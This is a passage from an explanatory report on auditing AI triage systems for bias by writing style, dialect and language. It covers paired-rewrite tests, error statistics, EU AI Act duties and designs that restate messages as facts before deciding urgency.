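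On average, style made little difference. Complaints that imitated the writing of older, college-educated or higher-status people received slightly more generous remedies, but the share that won money never differed by more than half a percentage point between groups. When Priest added 2,000 complaints from an earlier stage of the study, the widest gap was 0.84 points, and low-status versions won money about 8% less often than high-status ones. GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and status were associated mainly with vocabulary, grammar and politeness, and much less with the content of the complaint.

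Decisions on individual complaints varied more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

| Model | Two versions of a complaint get different decisions about money | Complaints whose 36 versions do not all get the same decision about money |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 2.6% to 3.3% | 10.0% to 12.6% |

GPT-4o-mini awarded money in 8.6% of cases. If it had awarded the same number of payments at random, two versions would have received different decisions about 16% of the time. The actual rate was 3.8%, which is far lower but still matters to the people affected.

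Wording may not account for all of that 3.8%. When GPT-4o-mini assessed identical texts again on another day, it chose a different remedy 2.8% of the time. Some rewrites also changed the facts. In a sample of the rewrites, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged a material change in 3.3% and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. But excluding the flagged versions barely reduced the disagreement.

All three models responded much more to facts than to style. Priest had GPT-4o-mini edit each of 200 complaints in two ways. One version added a documented error by the company, and the other presented the problem as the customer's own mistake or as something the customer had agreed to. For each model, the average difference in remedy between these two versions was at least 49 times the largest average difference between styles.

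The small average gaps are reassuring, but only for the groups that Priest studied. The writing styles were models' imitations of how people write and did not include dialects or second-language English. The models tested also chose a remedy rather than a place in a queue, and no reference label showed which decision was right.

### Systems already in use

Public bodies already use software to sort messages, letters and calls, though the software does not always use large language models. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published records of two such systems.

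DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a program that checks about 2 million messages a month from people who claim Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. It searches each message for particular words and phrases, gives each a weight, and flags the message if the estimated risk of harm is high enough. Staff use the flags to decide which messages to read first. DWP considered large language models but does not currently use them for this.

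In 2024, the program caught about 80% of urgent messages, and about 15% of the messages it flagged were urgent. DWP lists non-standard spelling as a risk and points out that staff eventually reply to every message. It gives no results by language or writing ability. This is a serious gap because the developers removed very infrequent words, which would include unusual misspellings, before training the program. The labels for urgent messages also came from staff who had checked only messages containing particular keywords. An urgent message without those keywords could therefore count as non-urgent, and the 80% figure may leave out some of the people whose phrasing the program handles worst.

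DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes a tool that reads about 25,000 letters a day, including handwritten ones. The tool lists writers who may be vulnerable, for instance because of suicidal thoughts, domestic abuse or money trouble, and staff decide whether to act. It uses BART, a small language model much older than current chatbots. The tool's developers tested it on at least 15 invented documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters, then reviewed its output daily after launch. DWP mentions an equality analysis but gives no results for people who write poor English or have untidy handwriting.

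With phone calls, accent can matter as well as wording. According to *Force using AI to help the most vulnerable callers* (Jacques, 2025), West Midlands Police in England uses an AI system to analyse all its non-emergency calls and fast-track people at risk of domestic violence or self-harm, and reports of missing children. The force had also tried a voice assistant. The BBC's *Police worried 101 call bot would struggle with 'Brummie' accents* reports that the force's list of risks included whether the assistant would understand people from the Birmingham area.

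Other call systems mainly filter out routine requests so that people with urgent problems can reach a call taker faster. In a 2025 test in Fairfax County, Virginia, AI handled almost 150 non-emergency calls in about two hours, according to WTOP's *Fairfax Co. pilots AI for nonemergency 911 calls* (2025). The UK government's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time* describes a planned system that will work out why someone is calling the police and direct them to the right service. None of these police and emergency services appears to have published a test of how well its system works for callers with different accents, languages or ways of speaking.

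English councils use AI mostly for paperwork. MHCLG Digital's *Cutting admin, not corners* (2026) describes a government team's work with homelessness officers, who spend much of their time drafting documents and gathering information. *AI in local government* (2026), a review of 101 examples, found that the most common uses were note-taking, transcription and translation, although some councils use chatbots to triage requests. The University of Warwick's *AI in LA triage services* outlines research into whether such systems create barriers for disabled people and people with limited English, including those who need housing.

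Landlords face a similar problem with repairs. Wordnerds, a company that tags tenants' calls, emails and complaints against 29 official hazards, says tenants never describe a hazard the way the regulations do. It does not appear to have published a test of whether the accuracy of its tagging varies with tenants' writing ability either.

Platform Housing Group, a landlord with 50,000 homes in England, has also used machine learning since 2023 to identify "silent" tenants, who never ask for help. Youde reports in *Is AI a quickstep to better services?* that some of these tenants were hoarders who lived in poor conditions and had not been reporting repairs.

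## How to audit a triage system for need-tracking

An organisation can test whether its triage system tracks need by sending it pairs of requests that differ only in wording and pairs that differ in need, then comparing the answers within each pair. This doesn't require knowing how the model works. The method suits a clinic's inbox, an emergency call centre or a housing office, although housing officers will find it harder to agree on the right answers.

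### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of real requests from every priority level. A sample of requests that the system or a keyword search has already flagged would leave out the ones it handles worst. Emergencies are rare, so this takes a lot of reading. If one request in 20 is an emergency, finding 400 means going through about 8,000.
2. Write a second version of each request that changes one feature, such as spelling, dialect or tone. Some pairs should start from a fluent original and others from a plain one. Otherwise all the rewritten text is on one side, and the system may be reacting to the rewriting.
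3. Have someone list the facts in both versions and look for any that the rewrite dropped, changed or added. Then have qualified people judge the urgency of each version, with nobody seeing both versions of a request, and discard the pairs whose urgency has changed.
4. For some requests, write another version that keeps the style but changes a decisive fact. A headache that peaked within seconds might become one that built up over hours. Qualified people should confirm that the urgency has changed.
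5. Run every version several times through the complete live system, including its instructions, its follow-up questions and the rule that turns an answer into a place in the queue. Each run should start a new conversation, so that one version cannot affect the answer to another.
6. Compare the answers, then read the pairs in which they differ.

If the system ranks people by comparing them, the team should also check for circular judgments.

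Reading the pairs can reveal causes that the statistics don't. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices, those of a clinician, a patient under financial and work strain, and a patient who talks about family, tradition and the body in metaphors. Twelve small open models then answered the exam questions.

In one case, the clinical version states that the patient has no hallucinations. In the third voice, the patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Eight of 11 models chose the right diagnosis, Pick's disease, from the clinical version, but eight chose Lewy body dementia, which is known for visual hallucinations, from the patient's version. A developer who compared the two versions would see what to fix, since the models seem to have treated the mention of spirits as a sign of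 hallucinations even though the patient had denied them.

### Four measures

The first two measures below use pairs with the same need. The under-triage gap uses only requests whose reference label is urgent, and need sensitivity uses the pairs from step 4.

- Flip rate = (pairs whose two versions get different urgency levels) / (all pairs)
- Directional shift = (pairs in which the plain version gets the lower urgency − pairs in which it gets the higher) / (all pairs)
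- Under-triage gap = (share of plain versions rated too low) − (share of fluent versions rated too low)
- Need sensitivity = (pairs in which the system's answer moves in the right direction) / (pairs in which a changed fact alters the correct urgency)

The flip rate and the directional shift require only that qualified people agree that paired messages express the same need. The under-triage gap requires a correct answer for each request, but a team can also calculate it for unpaired messages from two groups of real people. Need sensitivity is worth calculating separately for each style, because a system might raise the priority when a fluent message mentions a sudden headache but not when a plain one does.

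Stability alone is weak evidence that a system tracks need. The table shows how three useless systems would score on average if each could only escalate a request or leave it as routine.

| System | Flip rate | Under-triage gap | Emergencies missed | Need sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything routine | 0% | 0 points | 100% | 0% |
| Calls everything an emergency | 0% | 0 points | 0% | 0% |
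| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 0 points | 50% | 25% |

A system that labels every request routine gives the same answer however the request is worded, but it misses every emergency. A system that assigns priority by coin toss also favors no wording style on average, yet it changes its answer for about half the pairs of requests that describe the same need in different words.

A gap can also shrink through levelling down, where results get worse for the better-served group. When Singh and colleagues told their models to ignore how patients described their symptoms, the gap between the clinical voice and the other two narrowed by 14%. But accuracy fell by 1.3 points on the clinical voice and rose by only 0.1 on the patients' voices. An audit should therefore report the error rate for each style as well as the gap.

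### A worked example

Suppose a team tests the system on 400 pairs of messages. The two messages in each pair describe the same emergency, one fluently and one plainly, and the system either escalates a message or doesn't.

| | Escalates the plain version | Does not escalate the plain version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalates the fluent version | 328 | 32 | 360 |
| Does not escalate the fluent version | 12 | 28 | 40 |
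| Total | 340 | 60 | 400 |

The answer differs in 32 + 12 = 44 of the 400 pairs, so the flip rate is 11%. The system misses 60 of the 400 plain versions (15%) and 40 of the 400 fluent ones (10%), so the under-triage gap is 5 percentage points. The directional shift is (32 − 12)/400, also 5 points. The two figures match because every request here is an emergency and there are only two possible answers, so every downward move is a miss.

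To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the team needs only the 44 pairs that flipped. If style made no difference, a flip would be equally likely in either direction, and about 22 pairs would favour each version. McNemar's test measures how far the real split is from an even one. With b for the pairs that favour the fluent version and c for those that favour the plain one, the statistic is

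(b − c)² / (b + c) = (32 − 12)² / (32 + 12) = 400/44 ≈ 9.1

If style had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 9.1 only about 0.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. With 100 pairs in the same proportions, the split would be 8 against 3 and the statistic only 2.3. The gap would still be 5 points, but the team could not rule out chance.

The size of the gap remains uncertain even with 400 pairs. Its standard error is

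√[(b + c) − (b − c)²/n] / n = √(44 − 1) / 400 ≈ 1.6 points

where n is the number of pairs. This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.8 to 8.2 points.

Of every 10,000 emergencies that people report in the plain style, the system would miss about 1,500, compared with about 1,000 if the same people wrote fluently. The plain style therefore causes about 500 more missed emergencies, with a plausible range of 180 to 820. These figures are per 10,000 emergencies, not per 10,000 messages. If one message in 20 is an emergency, 10,000 plain messages contain 500 emergencies, and the system would miss about 25 more of them than if they were written fluently.

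### When the rewrite changes the facts

The most common threat to a paired test is a rewrite that changes more than the style. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues retested the ChatGPT Health scenarios, eight of 60 rewrites had this fault. At that rate, about 53 of the 400 pairs in the worked example would be faulty, more than the 44 that flipped.

A rewrite can add facts as well as drop them, so checking only for omissions is not enough. Singh and colleagues had a separate model confirm that each retelling kept every original fact, and three physicians who read 300 of the retellings found no facts omitted or altered. Yet the versions in patients' voices were more than twice as long as the clinical ones. Three models that looked for new medically relevant details, such as a home remedy, found them in 79% to 94% of the patients' versions and 23% to 61% of the clinical ones. About half of the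 patients' versions also no longer gave the age as a number.

Across all the cases, the patients' voices lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. The researchers then repeated the analysis on the 106 cases where both patients' versions stated the age and added at most one relevant detail. The loss there was 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 10.5), so differences in content seem unlikely to explain the whole effect.

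The model that wrote the retellings had used a higher randomness setting for the patients' voices than for the clinical one. It was too late to fix this, so Singh and colleagues could not attribute the remaining loss to voice alone. An audit team that uses a model to write its pairs should use the same settings for both versions. It could also add control pairs, in which the model rewrites a fluent message in different but equally fluent words. If the control pairs flip as often as the others, the style under study is probably not the cause.

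### Dialect that nobody speaks

A model asked to write in a dialect may produce a caricature, and the triage system could fail on the caricature but handle real speakers well, or the reverse. The physicians in the study by Singh and colleagues rated the metaphorical voice as slightly less realistic than the clinical one (4.2 against 4.9 out of 5), but agreed poorly about which retellings were realistic, so the researchers treat the voices as templates rather than depictions of real communities. Gourabathina and colleagues list a similar limitation in their 2026 comparison of models with physicians, because a model generated the hesitant and colourful wording.

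Pairs are better when speakers of the dialect write one side, or when the team starts from their messages and writes the standard version. Matched-guise studies of African American English took the second approach, using real tweets. The team can also compare unpaired real messages from different groups, as Khullar and colleagues did for script, but this comparison alone cannot show that wording causes a gap.

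### Noise and chance

Most models' answers vary even when the text is identical. Suppose the system in the worked example changes its answer to 6% of the fluent versions when the team resends them. Then only about 5 percentage points of the 11% flip rate exceed what repetition alone produces. This random variation affects the gap less, because changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

Repeated runs reduce noise, but how a team combines them affects the result. Gourabathina and colleagues ran each model three times on every message and took the majority answer, which makes sense if the live system also votes. If the live system reads each message only once, voting can hide part of the gap between wordings. Suppose the system escalates a certain kind of emergency 90% of the time in fluent wording and 80% in plain wording. A majority vote over three runs would raise those rates to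 about 97% and 90%, shrinking the gap from 10 points to less than 8. In that case, the team should average the runs instead.

Running the same requests again also doesn't increase the sample size. If a team ran 400 pairs three times, got the same proportions each time, and counted them as 1,200 separate pairs, it would report a McNemar statistic of 27 instead of 9. The result would look far more certain, even though the team had tested no new messages.

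An audit that covers many styles will find some gaps by chance, especially if it reports only the largest. Singh and colleagues estimated how large a chance gap could be by repeatedly shuffling the labels of the three voices within each case, which breaks any link between voice and accuracy. In 95% of the shuffles, the gap between the clinical voice and the worse of the other two was no more than 2.7 points. The smallest actual gap for any model was 6.9 points.

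They also used a stricter threshold for significance because they were making 24 comparisons. They divided the usual 5% by 24, which gives about 0.2%, and 23 of the 24 results passed. The worked example has a probability of about 0.26%, so it would narrowly fail if it were one of 24 comparisons. A team can use a less strict threshold if it decides in advance to test only the few styles that matter most to its users.

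### Disputed labels

A wrong reference label affects both versions in a pair, so it distorts the error rates more than the gap between them. The obvious pairs to check are the 28 in which the system escalated neither version. If a second panel decides that 24 of them are not emergencies, 376 pairs remain, and the system misses 16 of the fluent versions (4.3%) and 36 of the plain ones (9.6%). The gap grows only from 5.0 to 5.3 points, but the system now misses plain versions more than twice as often as fluent ones, compared with one and a half times as often before.

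Labels taken from nurses' old decisions are riskier, because if the nurses were biased against plain messages, a system with the same bias will pass the audit. New labels from a panel that judges each version separately can expose this bias, since the panel's answers should also stay the same within a pair. The team should report results separately for cases where the panel was unanimous and cases where it was divided. A gap that appears only in the divided cases is weaker evidence of error, though it may still determine who is seen first.

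### Answer formats and follow-up questions

An audit should use the same answer format as the live system, because the format can change the measured failure rate, as it did in the ChatGPT Health retest. If the system produces a score before it assigns a level, the team should compare the scores too, since a drop in score too small to change the level can still move someone down the queue.

A test that demands an immediate answer underrates a system that would normally ask how a headache began. If the test allows follow-up questions but the test patient answers all of them in full, it overrates the system, because real people misunderstand questions or stop replying.

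A more realistic test would give several people the same fact sheet and ask them to describe the problem in their own words, revealing further facts only when the system asks. The group should include people who write easily and people who don't. The team would then compare the final urgency, the facts the system obtained and the number of people who gave up. This test would also show the effects of facts people leave out, which paired rewrites cannot do. It costs much more than sending text to a model, so a team might use it for 20 or 30 important conditions and rely on paired rewrites for the rest.

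### Monitoring after launch

An audit describes one version of a system at one time, so its results may no longer hold after the supplier updates the model or a clinic starts serving people who write differently. Alamoudi and colleagues recommend that health services keep logs, record which version made each decision and revalidate the system periodically. They also want results reported for combinations of characteristics, such as age and ethnicity together, because an average for each characteristic can hide a badly served subgroup.

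In their example of a rule for triggering a review, the service would compare sensitivity, the share of urgent cases the system catches, and investigate if two groups differed by more than 5%. If that means percentage points, the system in the worked example would just pass, despite missing 500 more emergencies in every 10,000. A fixed threshold also causes false alarms when groups are small. If the system truly catches 90% of emergencies in two groups of 100 emergencies each, the measured rates will differ by more than 5 points about one time in five. A service should consider the gap, the number of cases and the confidence interval together.

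To calculate sensitivity, a service has to estimate how many urgent requests the system rated as routine. Staff can do this by re-reading a random sample of the routine requests. Suppose that in one month the system escalates 1,000 requests, of which 400 are truly urgent, and leaves 9,000 as routine. Staff re-read 300 of the routine requests and find three urgent ones, or 1%. That suggests about 90 missed cases among the 9,000, and a sensitivity of 400/490, or 82%. With only three missed cases in the sample, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 95%, so the service would need to combine samples from several months.

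If staff re-read 300 requests that the system did not escalate and find none urgent, the true rate of urgent requests could still be as high as 1%, or 90 missed cases among 9,000. If a language group sends 5% of the requests, a sample of 300 includes only about 15 from that group, and its true rate could be as high as 18%. Sampling each group separately fixes this. Staff should not know what priority the system gave each request, which means mixing in some escalated ones, and they should read the requests soon enough to help anyone the system missed.

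A clinic could also compare outcomes across language groups, such as how long people wait, how often staff override the system, and how many patients given a low priority go to an emergency department within a few days. It may already record each patient's preferred language and need for an interpreter, and it can identify the script from the message. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of wording, because groups also differ in health, distance from a hospital and willingness to go there. A gap in outcomes is a reason to run a new paired test on that group's messages.

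Appeal counts can also mislead auditors. People who struggle to write a first request may also struggle to write a complaint, so a low number of appeals from a group does not mean the system serves it well. The share of appeals that succeed is more informative. If staff uphold 40% of the appeals from people with limited English and 10% of the others, many more people in the first group probably had grounds to appeal and didn't. A button that requests a call would let people challenge a decision without arguing in writing.

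### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires testing, documentation and monitoring for systems it classes as high-risk. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that classify emergency calls, prioritise emergency services or triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of what the list covers.

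| What the system does | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Rates the urgency of calls to 112, the EU's emergency number | Yes |
| Prioritises patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment | Yes |
| Rates the urgency of chats with a mental health crisis service without making a clinical assessment | Yes |
| Ranks applications for social housing | Yes, in the category for public benefits and services |
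| Transcribes emergency calls without rating them | Not in the emergency category |
| Schedules medical appointments | Not in the emergency category |

These examples could change because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, are not final. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* explains that, under the draft, one module with a listed use makes the whole system high-risk. A supplier therefore could not avoid the rules by placing a triage tool inside a larger product.

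The phrase "without making a clinical assessment" excludes a lot of medical triage. Software that assesses symptoms may instead count as a medical device, and some devices are high-risk under a separate part of the Act for regulated products. A program that sorts a general practice's ordinary inbox is harder to classify, because most messages are not emergencies but the program's main safety task is to find the few that are.

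As of December 2026, none of the high-risk duties applies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A public hospital that installs an Annex III triage system in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could run it for about three years before these duties apply.

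Once they do, providers (the companies that supply the systems) will have to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Commission's *Article 10* sets out this requirement and also requires the data to represent the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. It does not mention language, dialect or writing style, and it does not prescribe a paired test, a measure or a maximum gap.

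No rule in the Act expressly requires a test by writing style, but the general duty may require one in practice. If a system misses more emergencies when people write Hindi in Roman letters, that is a bias likely to affect their health, and a provider that expects such messages would find it hard to justify not testing for it. It remains unclear how much testing is enough. By late October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards meant to help providers comply, and it covers quality management.

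The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, including data from the organisations that use it. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties start, to issue guidance with a template for providers' monitoring plans.

Checking results by ethnicity or another sensitive characteristic raises a privacy problem, which the July amendment addresses. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows providers to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only if they cannot do so with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. A provider that can test for bias with invented pairs of messages therefore has no grounds to use patients'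 ethnicity records. Hospitals and other organisations that use the systems may process such data under the same conditions, but the amendment does not require them to look for bias.

People affected by a decision will also gain a right to an explanation, which could support appeals. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, someone who believes that a decision based on an Annex III system has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree. The right doesn't entitle them to a new decision, and they can use it only if they know that a system was involved and manage to ask.

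## Separating the facts from the wording before the decision

A triage system can split its work into a restating step, which turns the message into a neutral statement of facts, and a decision step, which judges urgency from that statement alone. A good restating step would turn either of the chest-pain messages from the start of this report, the fluent one or the one with missing articles, into something like "Chest tightness since 6 am, spreading to the left arm. Nausea and sweating. No relief from rest." The decision step would then have no information about which writer had the better English.

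If the decision step always gives the same answer to the same statement, two versions of a message can get different priorities only when their statements differ. The flip rate therefore can't exceed the share of pairs with different statements. But if the restating step loses a fact, no later step can recover it.

Some evidence suggests that models are better at restating information than at judging it. In the conversations that Srirag and colleagues tested, models identified warning signs but made little use of them when rating urgency.

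### Why the decision step should not receive the original

Giving a model the whole message and telling it to ignore the style would be simpler, but a similar approach did badly when Christian and Mazor (2026) tried it with race and gender in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They gave two old models, GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model, 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They measured how far each answer was from the one the model gave when the text mentioned neither race nor gender. The table shows the average distance for GPT-4.1, in log-odds of a "yes".

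| What GPT-4.1 received | Distance from its blind answer |
|---|---|
| The full text | 3.85 |
| The full text and an instruction to ignore race and gender | 4.64 |
| The full text and a request to answer as if it didn't know them | 9.24 |
| The full text, then a redacted copy to use instead | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced the preference for particular groups, but they made individual answers less like the blind ones. A fresh copy of the model that receives only the redacted text avoids this problem because the removed information cannot affect its answer.

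Signs of race and gender are easier to remove from a message than style. Deleting a few words and changing the pronouns is often enough to remove them, but style affects every sentence, so the restating step has to rewrite the whole message.

### Retelling a patient's account as a clinical note

Singh and colleagues, whose study included the earlier example of a patient who denied seeing spirits, tested the two-step design most directly. They used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to rewrite 1,000 exam cases in a clinical voice and two patSients' voices, a "socioeconomic" one that expressed many worries about money and work and a "cultural" one that used many metaphors. They tested 12 open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, which chose among four answers.

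Average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinical voice, 54.6% for the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% for the cultural one. The two patient voices averaged 9.6 points below the clinical voice, which is the penalty mentioned earlier. Larger models were more accurate, but their penalty was no smaller.

The questions were about diagnosis, treatment and tests, not urgency, and a model can name the wrong disease but still give the patient the right priority. The retellings also differed in more than voice, as described earlier. But in 84 of the socioeconomic versions, Gemini had accidentally included the entire original case after the patient's story. Models were still 6.8 points less accurate on these than on the clinical versions (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 10.6), so missing facts cannot explain the lower accuracy on those versions.

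The researchers then compared several remedies. One of the 12 models, a medical one, could not reliably produce the restated versions, so the table gives averages for the other 11.

| Method | Accuracy, clinical voice | Accuracy, patients' voices | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Instruction to ignore the voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
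| Reasoning and instruction together | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Extraction into fixed fields | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Fixed fields plus the original story | 62.6% | 56.1% | 6.5 |
| Fixed fields, a reasoning agent and medical tools | 53.5% | 49.5% | 4.0 |
| Rewriting as a clinical note | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

In the rewriting method, each model turned the account into a short clinical note in prose, then answered from the note alone. This halved the gap, raising accuracy by 3.9 points on the patients' voices but lowering it by 1.2 points on the clinical voice. For the patient who denied seeing spirits, two of the 11 models chose the right diagnosis from the patient's own account, and eight chose it from the notes they had written.

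Extraction also used two steps, but the model put the facts into a form with set fields such as symptoms, medications and test results. The gap narrowed about as much as with rewriting, but only because accuracy fell more on the clinical voice (8.1 points) than on the patients' voices (3.2 points). Adding an agent and tools produced the smallest gap and the lowest accuracy.

In a sample checked by a model, the form kept 72% to 73% of the facts in the patients' accounts, while the note kept 81% to 84%. The form had no field for home remedies or exposures, so a better form might keep more.

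Step-by-step reasoning scored the same 58.6% as rewriting on the patients' voices and 4.3 points higher on the clinical voice. Rewriting left a smaller gap between the voices than reasoning did only because it did worse on the clinical one. However, it corrected more of the errors that seem to come from the voice. Among cases that a model had answered correctly in the clinical voice but not in a patient's, rewriting fixed 57% and reasoning fixed 41%. Singh and colleagues propose combining the two methods but did not test this.

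Part of the gain from rewriting also came from giving the decision step the exam's own wording of the question, whereas a model answering directly read the patient's version. In the 207 cases where both patients' versions already contained the exam's wording, rewriting narrowed the gap by 3.3 points instead of 5.6.

### Facts that the note loses or invents

Models sometimes filled in missing details when they rewrote accounts as notes. About 34% of the notes based on patients' voices stated an age that the account did not give as a number, and the typical error was eight years. A vital sign, test result or dose that was not in the account appeared in 29% of the notes from the socioeconomic voice and 19% of those from the cultural voice, compared with 8% for the clinical voice. Invention rates ranged from 5% for Gemma 3 to 39% for Ministral.

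Many notes also added stock denials such as "no known drug allergies". These could be especially dangerous in triage. If a note added "no sudden onset" for the woman who wrote only "I have had a headache since yesterday", she would seem to have denied a symptom she never mentioned. In the earlier example, the chance of a bleed would then seem to be 0.1%, when her message implied about 0.7%.

Facts missing from the notes seem to account for most of the gap that remained after rewriting. The notes included 96% of the facts from accounts in the clinical voice, but only 84% from the socioeconomic voice and 81% from the cultural one. When the researchers adjusted for these losses in the sample they checked, the remaining penalty disappeared. If the decisive fact is left out as often as any other, even a perfect decision step would lack it for 4 of 100 clinical accounts and 16 to 19 of 100 patients'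 accounts.

### Rules that clinicians can edit

The charity Noora Health has taken the urgency decision away from the model altogether. Its nurses in India answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies, and have to spot the emergencies among them. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, describe the system that helps them:

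1. Gemini 2.5 Flash translates the message into English.
2. A model picks out symptoms from a list that clinicians wrote, along with context such as the stage of pregnancy. The list links 745 everyday phrasings to 184 symptoms. For example, "bachcha move nahi kar raha" (Hindi for "the baby is not moving") corresponds to "reduced fetal movement".
3. A program combines these with the patient's record, such as her due date, and applies fixed rules to decide whether the message is an emergency.

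The clinicians prepared 231 rules. Some require only one symptom, such as a seizure. Others require a combination. For example, burning urination in pregnancy is an emergency only with a fever, and reduced fetal movement is one only after the first trimester.

The researchers tested the system on 427 real messages, 147 of which the charity's clinicians had labelled as emergencies. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

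| System | Emergencies caught (of 147) | False alarms (of 280) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of danger signs (the old system) | 83 | 44 |
| Model with the full rules in its instructions | 123 | 87 |
| Model extracts symptoms, fixed rules decide | 119 | 73 |

The new system missed 28 emergencies, down from 64 with the old one. Nearly all of this improvement came from writing down the rules that clinicians already followed. A model that received the rules and made the decision itself did about as well. The main reason to separate the facts first is therefore that staff can trace an error to its source and fix it. Jagga and colleagues give four examples from their validation messages.

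| Message, in brief | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 | Missed, because the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk | Clinicians extend the rule to all pregnancies |
| Woman past her due date | Missed, because the list had no such symptom | Clinicians add a symptom and a rule |
| Question about what to do if an unborn baby's lungs swell | False alarm, because the model recorded breathing difficulty in the mother | Engineers limit extraction to symptoms the patient reports |
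| Bleeding a month after a caesarean | False alarm, because the rule covered any prolonged bleeding | Clinicians narrow the rule |

Clinicians have added 48 rules since the system went live in June 2026, without engineers having to retest the model each time. The system has triaged 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them as emergencies. Nurses overruled 17.8% of the flags and did not report more missed emergencies than before.

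The live results look better than the test results, but the two are hard to compare. The system raised a false alarm on 26% of the non-emergencies in the test, but flagged less than 26% of all messages in live use. The live messages are probably easier to triage. Nurses under time pressure may also leave some false alarms uncorrected, and the figures include a missed emergency only if a nurse notices it.

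The study also doesn't show whether the system tracks need across writing styles, because it included no pairs of messages describing the same need in different styles. The share of emergencies caught ranged from 73% in Punjabi to 87% in Telugu, but there were only 11 Punjabi emergencies, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Unlike the nurses, the system doesn't ask for missing facts.

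### A checklist for every complaint

A second rule-based system covers a wider range of complaints. In *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 chose one of 314 guidelines that nurses use for telephone triage, then answered the yes-or-no questions in it. The questions run from the most urgent to the least, and the first "yes" determines what the patient should do.

On 566 invented cases, the system gave the correct recommendation 95% of the time. GPT-5.2 alone was correct in 47% of cases, mostly because it over-triaged. When it read the chosen guideline and made the recommendation itself, it was correct in 90%. As in India, most of the improvement came from supplying the rules.

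The test favoured the system because the guidelines' publisher had written each case to match a particular question. On two outside sets of cases, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that those cases lacked the detail the guidelines require, so a nurse would have had to ask a question first. The system instead assumes that any finding not mentioned is absent, which is wrong for the woman with the headache. It also starts from notes written in the style of a nurse's record, so it was never tested on patients' own wording.

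### One message through both designs

Suppose a pregnant woman writes: "8 month. baby quiet since last night not moving much. last time i came doctor said its nothing and was angry. i am so scared." The table shows how a one-step system and two kinds of two-step system might handle her message.

| | One step | Rewriting, then a model | Extraction, then rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the decision | The whole message | "Eight months pregnant. Reduced fetal movement since last night. Doctor found no problem at an earlier visit." | Reduced fetal movement, third trimester |
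| Decision | The model's judgment | The model's judgment | Emergency, by a fixed rule |
| Possible failure | Grammar, fear or the doctor's opinion sways the model | The note adds "no bleeding" | The model finds no listed symptom, so no rule applies |

Rewriting the note removes the poor grammar but keeps the doctor's earlier reassurance, because that is part of the patient's medical history. Restating a message therefore doesn't protect against an outside opinion that could lower its priority. The fixed rule does, because it doesn't use what the doctor said.

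The rules have the opposite weakness. If she had written only "baby quiet today", the model might not match "quiet" to any symptom on the list, and her message would count as routine. A prose note would include the word, and the decision step might interpret it correctly. Fixed rules suit dangers that clinicians have foreseen, but a prose note can also describe ones they haven't. A clinic could run both and use the more urgent answer, but it would get more false alarms.

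### When the restating step is biased

A fair decision step does not help if the statement it receives already plays down someone's need. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) found this problem in summaries of care records. Rickman made male and female versions of records about 617 older people in London and had models summarise both. Llama 3 showed no significant differences, but Gemma, another model from 2024, described men's health problems more directly than women's.

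In one pair, Gemma's summary of the man's record listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The summary of the same record for a woman mentioned only a fall and "subsequent health complications". Invented diagnoses were very rare, so the differences came mainly from what the summaries left out. A system that received only the woman's summary would have no diagnosis to act on, although Rickman did not measure decisions about care.

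Dialect could cause similar errors. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models tended to continue African American English text in standard English, most strongly after double negatives such as "ain't nobody". The study did not test summaries. But if someone writes "I can't feel nothing in my arm", a restating step that takes the double negative literally would record that the arm has feeling and omit a sign of a possible stroke.

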